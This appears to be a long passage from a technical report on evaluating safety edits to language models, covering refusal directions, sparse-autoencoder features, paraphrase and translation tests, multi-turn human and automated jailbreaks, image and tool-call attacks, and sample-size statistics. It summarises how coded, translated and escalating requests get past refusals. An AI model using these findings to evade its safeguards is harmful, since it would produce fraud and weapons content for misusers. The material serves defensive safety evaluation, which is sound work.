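*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the request ends. The models' activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at its last token, and by whether the model would refuse after the added tokens. The two groupings didn't always match. The paper also identifies a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In a task designed to separate the two, steering along these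 directions had opposite effects on the reply.

An edit that strengthens refusal therefore depends on something else to identify the harmful requests. If the model doesn't represent a payroll scam as harmful, strengthening the link between that representation and refusal won't help. Kwon gives a rough idea of how much a single harmfulness direction can miss. A linear probe trained on one benchmark gave that benchmark's harmful requests an average score of 0.97 out of 1, but unsafe requests from another benchmark averaged only 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. The model might still have a single representation of harm that covers both sets and that the probe failed to learn, but an edit built on that probe would have missed the same requests.

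Representation rerouting (RR), described in the previous section, trains on harmful answers, so its results are closer to evidence about producing the harm. However, the results come from outputs, which don't show how many processes produced them.

### Features that stay silent on some instances

Another way to choose a target is to break activations into smaller parts and edit the part that corresponds to the harm. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this, a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

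h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_k d_k, with most of the z's equal to zero.

Each d is a direction. A dictionary entry, or latent, "fires" on a text when its z is above zero, and people label it by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. A latent labelled "phishing" can miss instances of phishing in two known ways, so an edit that targets it may miss them too.

In feature splitting, one concept becomes several latents, usually as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one latent for phishing, while a larger one has separate latents for fake bank, delivery and payroll messages. An edit to the bank latent would not change the other two.

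Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for phishing in general and (0, 1) for payroll, so that a fake payroll message produces the activation (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct this activation with two latents, one for each direction, or with a single latent along (1, 1). Because training favors using few latents, the SAE may learn the combined one. If it does, the general phishing latent won't fire on payroll scams, although it fires on most other phishing and its label looks right. An edit that acts only when this latent fires would then miss every payroll scam.

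In this example, the model itself still represents payroll scams as phishing. The dot product of (1, 1) with (1, 0) is 1, so a plain direction would have caught them. When a latent doesn't fire, the cause may therefore be how the SAE divides up the activations, so this doesn't prove that the model has separate representations. Either way, the tester has to check that the latent fires on every kind of request in the harm family, including those nobody used to choose it.

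Joad and colleagues used SAEs to compare their 11 categories, though they didn't measure splitting or absorption. For each category, they listed the 1,000 latents, out of 16,384, that best separated refused requests from harmless ones. Any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 latents, which fits their idea of a shared core. They also report that about 880 latents appear in all 11 lists, which can't be right if some pairs share only 731. The labels were less stable than the lists. One latent was labeled "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on the data about crimes. An engineer who chose this latent by its label would get a different idea of its scope from each dataset.

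### Training on one harm and testing on the others

The most direct test is to train an edit on one kind of harm and measure whether it stops another, without examining the internal geometry. Zou and colleagues did this with RR. They divided their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each and tested every version on all six. They averaged the results over plain requests and five attacks.

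The results suggest that the six harms have partly shared representations. Training on one category gave some protection against the others, but how much depended on the category chosen. Attack success was low when the training and test categories matched, and otherwise depended largely on how close the two were. Broad categories, such as "Harmful" and "Illegal Activities", gave more protection against the other harms than narrow ones such as cybercrime. The researchers describe the edit on Mistral as relatively robust to a change of category, so how far an edit transfers also depends on the model.

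Broad training could help because it reaches something that all the harms share. It could also help because a varied collection is more likely to include an example near any given test request, even if each harm has its own representation. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing on a kind of phishing that resembles nothing in the training data could, because only a shared representation would extend to it.

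A company can run the same kind of test inside one harm family. For phishing, it could leave every payroll scam out of the tuning set, apply the edit and test on payroll scams. It needs the attack success rate (ASR) of the unedited model and of a second edit tuned with payroll scams included:

transfer = (ASR unedited − ASR with payroll left out) / (ASR unedited − ASR with payroll included)

Suppose the three rates are 40% for the unedited model, 10% with payroll scams left out of the tuning set and 2% with them included. Transfer is then (40 − 10) / (40 − 2), or about 0.79, so an edit tuned without payroll scams achieves about 79% of the reduction achieved by one tuned with them. Repeating the test with a different subtype left out each time shows which subtypes the edit reaches only when they are in the tuning set.

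### One broad edit or several narrow ones

This evidence favours a broad edit wherever the boundaries between harms are uncertain. Zou and colleagues got better transfer from broad categories, and several narrow edits leave gaps between them. If an engineer's list of phishing subtypes covers 95% of phishing requests and the narrow edits stop 99% of those, they stop about 94% of all phishing requests. The other 5% are stopped only if the edits transfer to them or the model already refuses them.

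However, a broad edit can work better against some harms than others, and an average doesn't show this. When Zou and colleagues applied RR to a model that also reads images and attacked it with altered images, the ASR averaged 14.3% over 133 harmful requests. It was 0% for hate speech, 18.5% for fraud and 22.9% for illegal activity. A company worried about phishing would need the fraud figure, and preferably one for phishing alone.

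Narrow edits make sense for filling the gaps that such results reveal, and for harms close to legitimate work, where a broad edit is likely to block more harmless requests. But engineers can't assume that edits which work separately will work together. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing a second direction, (0.6, 0.8), then gives (−1.92, 1.44), which has a component along the first direction again. To remove both, the engineers would have to remove the whole plane that contains them, along with more of whatever else the model stores there. Edits made by training can also interfere with each other, since they change weights that the whole model uses. After adding a narrow edit for payroll scams, the company should therefore repeat its tests on fake bank notices and deliveries, even if the earlier edit passed them all.

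## Does the edit still work when a request is reworded or translated?

Leaving payroll scams out of the tuning set tests whether an edit works on a new kind of phishing, while a paraphrase test keeps the kind of phishing the same and changes only the wording of the request.

### Building a paraphrase test

The engineers first need new requests, say 100 phishing requests written by people who have never seen the 200 used for tuning. They then reword each request several times. All versions of a request have to stay together in either the tuning set or the test set, because otherwise the test mostly shows that the edit works on near-copies.

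The rewordings should come from several sources, because each source introduces its own patterns. A chat model paraphrases in its own style, and a safety-trained one often refuses to rephrase a harmful request or tones it down. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used mostly translation software. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and gave each four new forms: a machine translation into a distant language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question written by a language model. The researchers acknowledge that the first three forms are not fully independent, because the same software produced them.

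Rewording can also remove the harm. A request for a fake bank email might turn into a question about why such emails fool people, and a helpful answer to that question isn't a failure of the edit. Testers therefore have to check that each version still asks for the same thing. In the study, a judge model classified 92% to 94% of requests in the first three forms as keeping their harmful intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions, so some of the apparent safety of indirect questions came from milder requests. The same model also judged the answers, so its errors could affect both checks.

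The tester then runs the edited and unedited models on the same text, using the same settings and the same judge. The tester should compare the results for each request as well as the averages, because the averages will be identical if the edit stops the harm on ten requests and causes it on ten others.

Some answers would change even if the request stayed the same. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues sent each original request five times to two of their models, at the setting that makes word choice least random. The answers varied in wording, but they did not change from safe to harmful for any of the 370 requests. If a product uses a more random setting, each wording needs to be tested several times.

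### Rewordings that the model can't understand

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 440 unsafe requests across 44 topics, each altered in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion, codes and translation into five languages other than English. Mistral 7B Instruct helped with 67% of the plain requests but with none of them when they were written in one particular code. Most models answered coded requests with nonsense, which the benchmark counts as a refusal.

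If the engineers apply their edit to Mistral and also measure 0% on coded requests, they can't attribute that result to the edit, because the unedited model scores 0% too. To find out whether the model understands the code, they can ask the unedited model for something harmless in the same code, such as a birthday message. If it can't write one, they should exclude the coded requests from any estimate of the edit's effect.

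Testers should repeat this check for each new model. GPT-4o helped with 30% of the plain requests, but with 42% and 46% of the requests written in two of the four codes. The effect of translation also differs between models. Translating requests into Malayalam lowered Mistral's rate of helping from 67% to about 9%, apparently because Mistral understands the language poorly, but raised Gemma 7B's from 18% to 73%.

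Ordinary changes of style had smaller effects. Technical vocabulary raised the rate by 8 to 19 percentage points on all eight models tested this way, while phrasing the request as a question lowered it slightly on six of them. None of these models had an activation-level edit, so the figures can help a tester choose rewordings but don't show whether an edit would withstand them.

### Three scores, and what each one hides

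Suppose the engineers reword each of their 100 new requests in ten ways, and the edited model produces a phishing message for 20 of the 1,000 rewordings. The mean attack success rate (ASR) is 2% whether the edit misses two requests completely, failing on all ten wordings of each, or has small gaps across twenty requests, failing on one wording of each.

The share of harms for which at least one rewording succeeds separates these cases, at 2% in the first and 20% in the second. If each rewording succeeds independently 2% of the time, the expected share is

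1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

so about 18 of the 100 requests would have at least one success. With 50 rewordings per request, the share would be about 64%, although the edit is no worse. The score therefore means little unless the tester also gives the number of rewordings. It also hides how easy a failure is to find, since one success in ten counts the same as ten in ten. In practice the share is usually lower than the formula predicts, because rewordings of one request tend to fail together. Zhou and colleagues calculated that independent failures at their measured rates would have affected 26% to 58% of requests, depending on the model. They observed 12% to 28%.

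The third score is the change in ASR between the original requests and the reworded ones. It measures how much the edit's performance depends on wording, but not how well the edit works. An edit that fails on 30% of requests in every wording has a change of zero. The change can also be near zero when wording does matter, because increases on some requests can cancel decreases on others.

The table shows how far the scores can diverge, using three of the five models that Zhou and colleagues studied. The second column averages the study's rates for the four new forms.

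| Model | Original wording | Mean of four rewordings | Change, in points | Harmful answer to at least one of the five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.9% | +0.5 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 9.0% | −5.9 | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 14.9% | −4.0 | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 13.0% of the test requests safely in the original wording but harmfully in at least one other, even though the first three columns suggest that rewording made it safer. These models were also unedited and are now old. To test an edit, the engineers would compute all three scores with and without it, because an 18% share is a good result if the unedited model's share is 90% and a poor one if it is 20%.

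### How much an edit's effect varies between prompts

Few researchers have run a full paraphrase test on a safety edit. *SteerProbe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested three safety-steered versions of a model that reads text and images on 168 requests. For each version, some of the 18 fixed reformulations raised the rate of harmful answers.

There is more evidence on steering vectors for other behaviours. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for 40 datasets covering traits such as sycophancy, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each prompt was a question with two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. For each prompt, they measured

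m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m. The slope of that line is the prompt's "steerability". If m rises from 1 to 3 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 2. If m falls from 1 to 0, the slope is −1, and the vector has pushed the model away from the trait.

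Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the prompts had negative ones. An average can hide this, since slopes of 2 and −1 average 0.5, as if the vector worked weakly on both prompts. Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the answer with the trait was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", although the researchers had balanced these labels in the data used to build the vectors. A phishing edit could likewise depend on something incidental, such as whether the request is a command or a question, and balanced tuning data might not prevent it.

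Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts generally worked on the changed ones too, though less strongly on average. Across datasets, the rank correlation between a vector's effect on the original prompts and its effect on the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. If that holds for safety edits, an edit would be least reliable on the rewordings that matter most, the ones that make a model comply when it would normally refuse. But the link between similar behavior and better transfer was weak, and the models were choosing between two answers, which is a very different task from writing a phishing message.

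Later work on other kinds of edit suggests the same. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes edits that change which task a model performs. Most edits built from some phrasings still worked on others, but noticeably less often. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined edits that make models more willing to comply. The edited models still refused plain harmful requests but became less safe on disguised ones. The activations for disguised requests overlapped with those for harmless requests, so an edit based on the difference between the two affected both. A safety edit that relies on the same difference could miss disguised requests for the same reason.

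### Translation

A translation test needs a speaker of each language to check the requests, because a bad translation can make a request harmless or meaningless. It also needs a judge that works in each language. Zhou and colleagues compared their judge with a human annotator using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For harmful answers, kappa was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text.

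The widest test of steering across languages, *CLaS-Bench* (2026), measures control over the language of the answer, not its safety. Native speakers corrected translations of 70 harmless questions into 31 languages, and researchers used steering vectors to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. The score, out of 100, combines how often the model used the right language with how relevant its answers were. The best method overall computes its vector as the difference between average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. It scored above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages, but 49.8 for Swahili, 32.9 for Georgian and 15.6 for Maltese. An English instruction to answer in Maltese scored 68.7, so an inability to write Maltese doesn't fully explain the vector's low score.

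An edit can also keep its intended effect in another language but make the answers worse. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B to bring particular concepts into its answers and compared English with the average of four other languages. With the averaging method, steering raised the score for how clearly the concept appeared by 0.31 points in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 2. But relevance to the question fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A phishing test would count incoherent answers as successes for the edit, so the engineers should also send harmless requests in each language and check that the model still answers them properly.

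Models refuse harmful requests at very different rates in different languages, even before any edit. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and checked the translations by translating them back into English. Unedited Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 2.3% in French, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction made the models comply more in every language, so these languages share at least part of the refusal mechanism. However, a safety edit would add refusal rather than remove it, and that may not transfer as well.

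Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested that case on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with three languages for which models have little training text. Adding the English refusal direction changed compliance with harmful requests as follows:

| Language | Unedited | With the English refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
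| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The edit cut compliance by about half in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model still complied with more than two in five requests. Testing only in Belarusian would have made the edit appear to carry over almost perfectly. The figures may overstate the remaining harm because "compliance" here includes any answer that isn't a refusal, even a confused one. Some translations may also be faulty, because Ivanova checked them using knowledge of related languages such as Russian and Farsi.

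Ivanova's removal experiments suggest that computing a direction from requests in the weak language may not close such a gap. Removing a real refusal direction should raise compliance, but removing the Bashkir one lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, and removing the Tajik one left compliance in Tajik at 92%. Removing the Tajik direction did raise compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 72%, so Ivanova goes a little too far in concluding that directions from such languages don't reliably control refusal in any language.

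## Does the edit hold when the setting changes, as in long conversations, images or agents?

Translating a phishing request changes its words, but the model still receives one message and writes one answer. People can also ask for phishing at the end of a long conversation, with a picture attached, or through an agent that sends the email itself. New wording and new settings are both distribution shifts, meaning that the inputs a system receives in use follow a different distribution from those its engineers tuned it on. The two shifts need different tests, and unlike a paraphrase test, a setting test keeps the request the same, as far as possible, and varies what surrounds it.

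### Why the activations move

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the sentence "Your account will be suspended" produces different activations right after a request for a phishing email than after ten messages about a bank's staff training. Suppose an edit acts only when an activation's component along v = (1, 0) is above 2. If a token in that sentence has the activation (3, 4) after the direct request and (1.5, 5) after the long conversation, the edit acts only after the direct request.

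Tool calls and images can shift activations too. In a tool call, the harmful text sits inside a structured command, among function and field names. A separate network turns an image into vectors, which may not resemble those of any word. If an edit was tuned on 200 typed requests, its tuning data included neither tool calls nor images.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, information a model represented as factual at the start could end up represented as non-factual, and the reverse. This happened to information related to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stayed the same. The paper is about concepts such as factuality, so it doesn't show that a safety edit would fail. But it suggests that putting unrelated chat before a phishing request is a weak test,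 and that a better one would use earlier messages about banks, passwords or whatever the phishing message will imitate.

### Expert testers in long conversations

In the best-known test of a change of setting, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced human testers a chat window and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The testers could send as many messages as they liked but could not see the model's internals or write any part of its answers. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people might try the same one. An attempt counted as a success only if a second person and then GPT-4o agreed that the answer was harmful.

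The testers attacked four defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two were RR and latent adversarial training. The third, Cygnet, is a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. The fourth, DeRTa, targets outputs instead of activations and trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer. For comparison, the researchers also ran six automated single-message attacks, two of which had full access to the weights, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

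| Attack success rate | RR | Latent adversarial training | Cygnet | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 87.9% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 0% (earlier tests) | 68.3% |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 0% (earlier tests) | 35.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that human testers had success rates above 70% against defences with single-digit scores on automated attacks. This is true of latent adversarial training and Cygnet, while RR did better at 51.7%, about six times its automated score. Cygnet's automated scores come from Zou and colleagues, who may have used a different system prompt, so its two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, a company choosing between Cygnet and RR by their automated scores would have picked Cygnet, which human testers broke more often.

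RR lacks worst-case coverage if the threat model is a few skilled people with a chat window and half an hour each. It failed on about half of the requests, and a successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average. The failure count is somewhat conservative, because GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the RR conversations that human reviewers had accepted. These results don't measure ordinary coverage, since the testers were looking for failures and most people in long conversations are not.

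It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the change of setting. About 92% of the successful conversations had more than one turn, but nobody asked the same testers to try with a single message, so the effect of longer conversations can't be separated from the testers' skill. Li and colleagues also warn against comparing the results one-to-one with automated attacks. The results also don't include the same testers' success rate against the unedited Llama-3, so they don't show how much each edit contributed. One tester wrote that the model with latent adversarial training felt only marginally harder to break than the normal Llama 3.

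After removing sensitive and export-controlled material, the researchers published the prompts from 537 of the successful conversations, but not the models' answers. There are 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six per conversation. A tester can replay them against a new edit, but this would be a static attack, because people wrote the prompts in response to a particular model's answers and a different model will answer differently.

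The same paper tested RMU, the method for removing hazardous knowledge, on 43 open-ended questions about biosecurity. The testers succeeded on 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. At least some of the knowledge therefore remained after RMU, although the paper that introduced the method had reported that adversarial attacks did not recover it. The testers found these questions harder than the HarmBench requests, even with no time limit on each question and 240 hours in total. Few had any training in biology, so a specialist might have done better.

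### Automated conversations

Long conversations are easier to repeat when a language model takes the tester's place. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a language model gradually escalated each conversation over at most ten turns, with 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 54.2% against the version with RR. RR reduced the success rate by about 16% in this test, compared with a 90% reduction in the average success rate on Zou and colleagues' single-message tests.

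One of the ten goals was a phishing email, for which the success rate fell from 83.3% to 75.0%. The rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions for an incendiary weapon, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for converting a firearm. Each figure comes from so few attempts that the changes for phishing and firearms could easily be chance. An automatic scorer judged the attempts, and the researchers found that its judgments didn't always match their definition of success. Still, a company relying on RR to stop phishing would have little reason to think it works in conversations like these.

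A different automated attack might have given very different figures. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 24.1% to 81.8% for five multi-turn attacks on an undefended GPT-4o. One of these attacks succeeded 51.6%, 59.8% or 65.2% of the time, depending on which of three models scored its progress. A multi-turn score therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used and which model guided it.

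Their own defence, which they report works better combined with circuit breakers than either does alone, raises a further doubt about automated scores. It rewrites each answer to keep the meaning but make the attacker's scoring model misjudge how well the attack is going. This cut the average success rate against GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%, judged on GPT-4o's original answers. GPT-4o itself was unchanged, so the drop came from misleading the attacker. An edit that makes a model write gibberish may confuse an automated attacker in much the same way, and the low score would then overstate how well the edit works. People are less easily confused, and the testers in the 2024 study reported that when one gibberish answer from the RR model spoiled the rest of a conversation, they went back or started again.

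### A gap in the edit, or in the representation?

To find out why RR fails in long conversations, Bullwinkel and colleagues took five conversations they had carried out by hand, each ending in a harmful answer from the RR model. They gave the model the same final answer again, preceded by only the last exchange, then the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation. Because the wording of the answer stayed the same, any change in its activations had to come from the context.

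The researchers scored the activations with a probe, a small neural network trained to tell RR's harmful training text from its retain text. On tokens held out from training, the probe was right 99.9% of the time for the RR model and 99.7% for the original Llama. These figures may overstate the probe's accuracy, because they seem to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets.

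As the conversations grew longer, the probe tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The drop was usually sharpest at the second exchange, though not in the firearm conversation. When a direct request for the same thing replaced the whole conversation, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose again. The same harmful words therefore had different activations depending on what came before them. This counts against the first premise of the argument for RR, that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on how someone elicits it.

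When the researchers pasted the earlier conversation into a single user message, the probe gave nearly the same results and the attack generally still worked. So the content of the context matters more than the number of turns, and engineers who test only single messages should at least include some long ones. Hiding the model's own earlier answers raised the harmful share in some conversations and changed it little in others.

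These results have two possible explanations, which call for different repairs. The model may still represent the answer as harmful, but in a form that RR's short training examples never included. In that case, retuning the edit on conversations should help. Alternatively, the model may no longer represent the answer as harmful because nothing in the conversation has marked it that way. An edit that relies on that representation would then have nothing to act on, however strong it is.

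The original Llama showed the same decline as the RR model, so the edit didn't cause it. This is weak evidence for a gap in the representation. The probe was trained on single exchanges, and its two training sets came from different sources, so it may have picked up a difference in style that fades in conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that they can't tell how far the probe measures harmfulness. Five conversations with one kind of escalation are also a small basis for a general claim.

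A better test would use harmful and harmless conversations of similar length on the same subjects. The engineers would train a new probe on the final answers and test it on conversations it had not seen. If the probe works, the model's activations still differ usably between harmful and harmless conversations, and the engineers can retune the edit to target that difference. If the probe fails even with plenty of data, building a separate system that reads the whole conversation is probably a better use of their time than strengthening the edit.

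### Images and tool calls

RR has much better results on images and agents. For images, Zou and colleagues edited LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts pictures along with text, and let an attacker with full access to the model adjust each picture over 1,000 steps. For agents, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 requests for harmful actions, each with functions the model could call, such as one that sends an email. In the harder version, the model had to begin its reply with the name of a function, so it could not open with a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

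| Test | Original model | Original with a safety prompt | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no attack | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Images altered by an attacker | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| Function calls, direct request | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Function calls, forced | 82% | 78% | 14% |

RR reduced compliance by 84% on altered images and by 83% on forced function calls, though the paper's text gives 84% and 83% for forced calls, measured against its two baselines. The safety prompt, an instruction to avoid harmful answers, worked fairly well until the model was attacked, when it had almost no effect. RR kept most of its effect in both cases, which is good evidence that an edit can work in these settings.

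RR's training included both images and agent tasks, so its results on them are not evidence that an edit carries over to a new setting. For the image test, the researchers trained on pictures paired with harmful requests and answers. For the agent test, they trained on harmful function calls, using one model to write the requests and another to carry them out. They removed training examples whose wording was close to the agent test, so the test used new requests in a familiar setting. An engineer who tunes an edit on typed phishing requests and then connects the model to an email account can't expect an 83% reduction based on these results.

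Measuring the carry-over would require another version of the model, with an edit trained only on text. The transfer formula used earlier for payroll scams also applies here. If the text-only edit reduced compliance on forced calls from 82% to 50%, transfer would be (82 − 50) / (82 − 14), or about 0.47. Training on text alone would then give slightly less than half the reduction that training on agent data gives.

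The agent test is also narrow. Each request states the harmful action openly, but a deployed agent may pick up a harmful instruction from a web page or do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Li and colleagues point out that models connected to browsers and terminals also read a lot of code and symbols, which differ even more from the short chats on which developers usually train refusals.

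### Can one result predict another?

Testing every setting is expensive, so it would help if the failure rate in one could predict the rate in the next. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied a related question by making models worse. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, medicine or extreme sports, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice on others, such as cooking and cybersecurity. Across many training runs, the two rates followed

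Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. The constants α and β are the intercept and slope of a straight line.

Suppose a similar line linked phishing in chat to phishing through an email tool, with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. If the unedited model complies with 50% of the requests in chat, the line gives −0.5 for the tool, or 31%. An edit that lowers the chat rate to 2.3% gives −0.5 + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.7, or 4.5%. The edit reduces the chat rate by a factor of 22 but the tool rate by a factor of only 7. When the slope is below 1, the edit's effect in the tested setting overstates its effect in the other.

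The lines fitted well when all five models were pooled. R², which is 1 when a line accounts for all of the variation, was at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main results, including some for a second trait, excessive flattery. The lines predicted less reliably for a model left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice. For medical advice after training on extreme sports, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. An engineer who used a line fitted to other models could therefore get predictions that are far off.

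The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. Unsafe advice spread less to other subjects when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. It isn't known whether a safety edit behaves the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues also induced unsafe advice by adding steering vectors to one model's activations, and found no consistent relation between the layer they steered and the slope.

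These results concern unsafe behaviour that the researchers put into a model, and removing it may not follow the same lines. Their domains are also conversation topics, not settings such as tool use. A company could still borrow the method by making several versions of its edit at different strengths, measuring each one in chat and in the email tool, and checking whether the results fall on a line. It would first need to run real tests in the email tool, so the method would save work only on later versions.

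The method is weakest when an edit shows no failures in chat. A rate of zero has no finite probit, so the researchers add half a failure to the count and one to the number of trials. The prediction then depends on how many requests were tested. The example line predicts a failure rate in the email tool of about 1.4% after no failures in 200 chat requests, but about 0.5% after none in 2,000, even though the edit could be the same in both cases.

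## What can be concluded when a test finds no failure?

No failures in 200 requests is weaker evidence than no failures in 2,000, and a short calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose the edit fails on a share p of phishing requests. A randomly drawn request passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent requests all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability equals 5%. At any higher rate, a clean test would be even less likely. Solving for p gives

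p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests the limit is 0.99%, so the edit could still fail on almost one phishing request in 100. A claim of 99.9% coverage needs about 3,000 clean tests. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the limit becomes roughly 4.6/n, or 1.5% after 300 tests.

Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, how many patients it followed, and for how long.

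The limit applies to one planned test of one edit. If a company tries ten versions that each fail on 1% of requests, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes 300 tests without a failure. Reporting only that version would make a 1% failure rate look unlikely, even though all ten versions have it.

### Random sampling and independence

The calculation assumes that the tester draws requests at random from the stated distribution and that the result on one request doesn't affect the chance of failure on the next.

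Most test sets aren't random samples. If ten colleagues write 300 phishing requests, the limit applies at best to requests those colleagues would write. A random sample of traffic stops being random if someone deletes the confusing requests, and even an untouched sample describes only the period it came from. OpenAI has come closer to a random sample by running new models on real prompts before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for the GPT-5 series, this predicted misbehaviour after release much better than the company's existing evaluations did. Outside testers can use public collections of chats, which gave weaker but useful predictions.

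Tests aren't independent if they share something that affects the result, such as an author, a template or an underlying request. Tests of an agent that remembers earlier tasks aren't independent either, so *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves such agents out of its reliability model.

### Ten wordings of the same request

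Suppose the 300 tests are really 30 harmful requests in ten wordings each. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of tests = n / design effect

Here m is the number of wordings per request, and the correlation ρ is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between requests. At ρ = 0 the wordings behave like unrelated requests, and at ρ = 1 all ten wordings of a request pass or fail together. With ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 tests count as about 55 independent tests.

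| Correlation within a request | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Adding more wordings of the same requests barely increases the equivalent number of independent tests. With ρ = 0.5, using 1,000 wordings of each request would raise that number from 55 to 60, while adding 30 new requests in ten wordings each would raise it to 109.

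*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this use of the design effect a first-order heuristic, because the formula describes variances, not the probability of a clean test. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each request has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For ρ = 0.5, that model gives a limit of about 3.4%. But the limit depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on ρ. If a few requests fail on about half of their wordings and the rest never fail, ρ is still about 0.5, but the limit is 5.0%.

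A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures. Ten failures on one request would suggest a high correlation, and ten failures spread across ten requests would suggest a low one. When all 300 results are the same, there is no variation between requests or overall, so the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero.

The tester can estimate ρ from the unedited model or a weaker version of the edit, since both produce failures. That estimate may be too low for the edited model, because the edit may remove the scattered failures and leave a few requests that fail in every wording. The cautious choice is to assume ρ = 1, count only the 30 requests and report a limit of 9.5%.

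Even a modest correlation between answers to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size when there are many answers per prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent answers.

### Repeated tries

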